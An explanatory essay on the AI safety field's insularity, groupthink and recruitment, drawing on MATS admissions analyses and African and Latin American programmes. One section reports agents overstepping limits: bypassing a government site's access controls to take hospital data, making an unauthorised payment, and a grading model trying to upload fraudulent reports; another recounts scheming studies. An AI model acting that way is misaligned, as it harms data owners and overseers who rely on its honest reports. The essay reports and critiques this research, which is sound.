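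Gillian Hadfield complained about missing disciplines. She said that researchers with technical training tend to assume a set of "human values" on which everyone can agree. Social scientists would tell them that norms emerge from how people deal with one another and shift over time. A researcher who assumes universal values will try to give an AI system the right list of them, while Hadfield wants systems that can work out a community's current rules by observing it.

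Three of the experts said the field had long underrated public opinion and government policy. Bernardi attributed this partly to a distrust of governments in rationalist circles, and Holly Elmore suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. A shared outlook plausibly led the field to overlook an important option. The field has since given policy more attention, and nearly half the people in the 2025 headcount work on policy, governance or advocacy.

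Money and friendship can also make opinions converge. Transformer's article on insularity reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024, and that researchers in the Bay Area often work with, live with and date one another. The article suggests that the field's interest in mechanistic interpretability may be one result. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. In 2024, two of these academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, attributed the subject's appeal partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

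Interpretability accounted for 35% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample, more than any other topic. This concentration may turn out to be wise, but interpretability's popularity is weak evidence of its value if the people who chose it share funders, employers and friends, because they are then less likely to have judged it independently.

The most detailed criticism of this sort came from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of sessions with his own chimpanzee. He found that the trainers had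 been unknowingly prompting the animal, and funding for ape-language research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in the work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and pretended to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated the browser. In another study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and treated the result as a warning that models might hide their abilities, though the model may only have been following instructions. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had yet passed formal peer review. Most came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community", which created a constant risk of groupthink.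 The critics said they wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

Summerfield and colleagues inferred the risk of groupthink from who wrote the papers and did not measure it. Their history of ape-language research also suggests a remedy besides recruiting people from other backgrounds. Terrace was an insider who had hoped to take his chimpanzee to Africa as an interpreter, and he found the error by changing his method. Summerfield and colleagues are insiders too, since their institute is the largest technical employer in the 2025 headcount. Control conditions and careful counting can expose a shared mistake even when the researchers all have the same background.

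### Speed, and what the field got right

Close networks have advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with some overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. These problems weaken the case for sending every result through a journal. But quick comments from colleagues will not expose an assumption they all share.

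Universities also overlooked alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Researchers who waited for academic approval would have started years later. In the example of the ten reviewers, the small AI safety community was then the outsider who saw what the others had missed. The shared-error argument therefore supports having several groups with different assumptions over merging them into one representative body whose members think alike.

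Since then, one of the field's oldest concerns, that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes, has become a practical problem. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune). In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission, although its written reasoning had repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. Another model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The four cases in Forlini's headline all dated from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

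These cases rebut the charge that the field worried about something imaginary. They also differ from the invented scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, because the government website and its data were real. It is less clear whether they amount to scheming. In both examples the model overstepped its limits to complete a task that people had set, which requires no secret goal. In a case from 6 October that looks more like deception, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. But 19 cases don't show how often agents behave this way, and Summerfield and colleagues had asked researchers for that kind of figure. The field foresaw disobedient agents, but that is not evidence that it chose well elsewhere, for example when it built most of its safety tests in English.

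## What has been done to widen entry, and has it worked?

Outsiders can catch a field's shared mistakes only if they can enter it. Technical researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, and the best data come from MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 4.6 men for every woman among its applicants, 4 among the fellows it admitted and 12 among its mentors. Women made up a slightly larger share of fellows than of applicants, but more than 90% of the mentors, who chose and supervised the fellows, were men.

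### Women's chances at MATS

MATS (2026) has since published 31 short analyses of its admissions online. They are unsigned, but they draw on internal records and end with advice for the next round, so MATS is evaluating its own admissions. *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender figures for four cohorts. Applicants "passed" if mentors judged them good enough to admit.

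| Cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Women among them | People who passed | Women among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 47 | 14 (30%) |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 56 | 12 (21%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 68 | 21 (31%) |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 107 | 30 (28%) |

Women's share of applicants rose with each round. The rise was less steady than it looks in the table, which starts after the summer 2024 round. That round had 2.6 men per woman, or about 28% women, and the biggest jump came between winter 2023–24 and that summer. MATS cannot tell whether its own efforts caused the increase or whether more women were entering the field anyway.

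The women's share of those who passed has no clear trend, but the numbers are too small to reveal one. In summer 2025, the share would have been 29% instead of 21% if four of the men who passed had been women. Combining the cohorts makes the comparison steadier. In total, 77 women passed, and about 80 would have if women had passed at the same rate as everyone else in their cohort.

Equal pass rates don't prove that the process was fair. If women apply only when they are very well prepared, a fair process would pass them more often than men. The figures also exclude the roughly 40% of summer 2026 applicants who gave no gender. The figures on race are even harder to interpret, because most groups are small and many applicants in one cohort left the question blank.

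For summer 2026, MATS introduced a central, partly blinded review of applications, in which a language model screened out weak ones and scored the rest. About 600 people went on to the mentors, who still ranked the candidates they wanted. Previously, each research stream (one or more mentors with a shared agenda) had mostly reviewed its own applicants, although MATS had centralised part of the work the winter before.

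After MATS introduced blinding, women's pass rate fell from 10.2% to 7.0% and men's from 9.3% to 8.3%, differences that could easily be due to chance. The number of applicants rose 70% between the two rounds, so nobody can isolate the effect of blinding. MATS concluded only that the new process made no dramatic difference to either sex.

### What selectors reward

MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal for three cohorts. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among participants in the programme, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

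The test may still be useful. Mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and those who got in despite a low score presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real link between coding and performance. Even so, MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That would help good researchers who have never practised such tests, but it could hurt people nobody in the field knows. In summer 2026, MATS sent 14 applicants to mentors based on their coding scores alone. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 weakest candidates who had advanced in the normal way. The group is tiny, but a test score is one of the few credentials an applicant can earn without knowing anybody.

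References favour well-connected applicants. In the same round, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who named a reference at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that this was the largest gap for any type of reference. The next largest was for references from academic AI researchers, with mentors ranking 11.3% of applicants who had one and 7.1% of those who did not. Some of the advantage is reasonable, since people with a reference from an AI safety organisation have often already done relevant work.

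In the previous MATS cohort, fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation scored 7.65 out of ten with their mentors, against 7.31 for the others. But MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found, in a sample of only 59 fellows, that the reference added no predictive power once central reviewers had scored the application. MATS still recommends making these references more prominent to mentors, as a quick way to tell whether an applicant is in the field. If the reviewers' scores already contain the useful information, this could mainly help applicants with the right acquaintances, rather than, for example, a capable engineer in Lagos or Lima who knows nobody at an AI safety organisation.

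MATS also looks at what applicants believe. It asked them to rank AI risks and scored each answer on how closely it matched a reference order, to gauge whether they wanted to work on safety "for the right reasons". Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. People who know the field's priorities probably also know its research, so the gap doesn't show how many applicants lost a place because of their opinions. But a programme that selects this way could recruit from many countries and still admit only people who rank AI risks the same way.

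### Other ways in

Programmes outside the main hubs are much smaller. The ILINA Program in Kenya trains African researchers, mostly in AI governance, though by 2026 its Junior Research Fellowship also had a technical track. ILINA offered each fellow $3,500 in 2024. It sought $12,000 per fellow in *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the funding website Manifund, to match pay at similar fellowships elsewhere. ILINA also said it had helped Africans join top fellowships and leading governance organisations.

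In South Africa, a three-month fellowship in Cape Town ended in April 2026. It covered cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together without conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that it took ten fellows, about 1% of applicants. The fellowship was not limited to Africans, and its fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Many more people want to enter the field than such programs accept. MATS was slightly less selective than the Cape Town fellowship, but its acceptance rate still fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

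Such efforts can be fragile. In Latin America, two of the best-known programmes, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and a fellowship at a university in Mexico City, have closed. The strongest remaining group, a community of a couple of hundred people in Buenos Aires, runs courses, workshops and a six-month scholarship, and its members publish technical papers. Similar groups work in India and South-East Asia, though figures on what happens to their trainees are hard to find.

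Remote courses reach more people at lower cost. At least six MATS staff members, including a former data analyst for a baseball team, took courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches mainly online. Their careers show that people can enter the field this way, but nobody can say how well the courses work without knowing how many students never found work in the field. Another MATS staff member founded Athena, a mentoring programme for women in AI safety research. It is also hard to assess, because results for its participants do not seem to be public.

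Some new programmes have opened where the field was already concentrated. OpenAI's safety fellowship offers desks in Berkeley, though fellows may work remotely. The Frame Fellowship brings in people with different skills, training them to make videos and other content about AI safety, but it is based in San Francisco. Its first cohort, from January to March 2026, had 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* explains that past involvement in AI safety counted in selection for the second cohort, so complete outsiders were again at a disadvantage.

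### When Africans set the priorities

Recruiting people from new places doesn't necessarily change what the field works on. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists research topics that would be familiar to AI safety researchers in Berkeley, including preventing large-scale biological attacks with AI and persuading governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risk.

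Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) set out different priorities in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The 25 contributors, all researchers or practitioners from Africa, borrow their categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, but illustrate them with African examples. Under malicious use, they first discuss surveillance by governments that do not tolerate opposition, citing facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda. They then discuss election interference, and the deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech that worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War.

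They also count dependence on American and Chinese technology companies as a safety risk and call it "something of a digital land grab". A San Francisco laboratory would be unlikely to list its own industry's expansion as a safety risk.

Their plan has five parts: protecting the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. Little of this exists yet. Only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

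The two African programmes are compatible. Segun and colleagues accept that the most advanced models pose risks to everyone, and better tests in African languages would also help close gaps in safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The programmes differ in emphasis, which suggests that nationality is not a reliable guide to opinion. Both were written by specialists, so neither can be taken to represent what African publics want.

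### Match the pool or enlarge it?

Some people in the field argue that a programme should expect its intake to resemble the people already qualified to apply. If 80% of computer science students are men, they say, a technical fellowship that aims for equal numbers will see diminishing returns from its recruitment efforts, and schools and universities should fix the imbalance instead. Opponents reply that AI safety may be narrower than the subjects it recruits from, and that programmes can reach people earlier through introductory seminars and direct encouragement to apply. Neither position requires lower admission standards for some groups, which would usually be illegal in the United States.

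MATS's experience supports enlarging the applicant pool. Women's share of its applicants rose from about 18% in winter 2023–24 to 31% in summer 2026, so the pool can change quickly. Because women passed at nearly the same rate as men, more women applying should mean more women admitted. The makeup of the wider industry evidently does not put a fixed limit on the share of women who apply, although MATS also takes applications for policy research, which attracts relatively more women than technical work does.

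The matching argument also depends on programmes being able to tell who is qualified. In three cohorts, the information in applications to MATS explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork. If so, a programme could select for varied training and outlook among its strongest candidates with little loss of quality.

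It is harder to show that entry has widened to people with less formal education. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials. But in its table, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts. The share then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are unaccounted for.

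### Hubs, visas and jobs

The case for gathering people in one city rests largely on trust. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners. They therefore preferred candidates who needed little help, and gave most weight to recommendations from colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Professors' letters counted for little because professors routinely call their students brilliant. A fellow who spends three months beside established researchers can earn a colleague's recommendation much more easily than someone who joins by video call. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes day-to-day contact with other fellows and researchers as a core part of the programme.

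But if personal endorsement decides who gets hired, people who cannot come to the hub miss out on job opportunities as well as good conversation. Some insiders also object on political grounds that living in Berkeley keeps researchers away from conservatives, regulators and lawyers whose support they may need. More fellowships in Berkeley would not solve that problem, regardless of who attended.

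Immigration rules exclude some people whether or not they have funding. MATS provides J-1 visas, which the United States issues to exchange visitors, and suggests London to people who cannot get one. But it offers no visa support for London, so this option mainly helps people who can already work in Britain. Whether someone can participate remotely depends on the mentor and the circumstances. Mox's *Global Expert Fellowship* uses the J-1 scheme to bring specialists to a shared workspace in San Francisco, which makes the hub there more international but does not move any of its work elsewhere.

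MATS removes most of the financial barrier for those it admits by paying $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full programme, and covering travel, housing and weekday meals. The Frame Fellowship also advertised flights, housing and a stipend, but one accepted fellow was raising money on Manifund for travel, accommodation and basic living costs.

Running fellowships in a cheaper city would make funding go further. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship put its full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. That is little more than MATS pays in stipends alone. The organisers also presented Cape Town as an option for researchers whom visa rules keep out of other countries.

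Most jobs, however, are still in the hubs. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, and names employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Latin America has no permanent university laboratory for technical alignment research, so people who train there mostly have to leave or work for organisations abroad. No regional programme seems to have published how many of its trainees found AI safety work locally. The Cape Town organisers point to growing demand for AI safety researchers at three South African universities. Without local jobs, regional training will make Berkeley and London more diverse but draw away the people best placed to build the field in their own countries.
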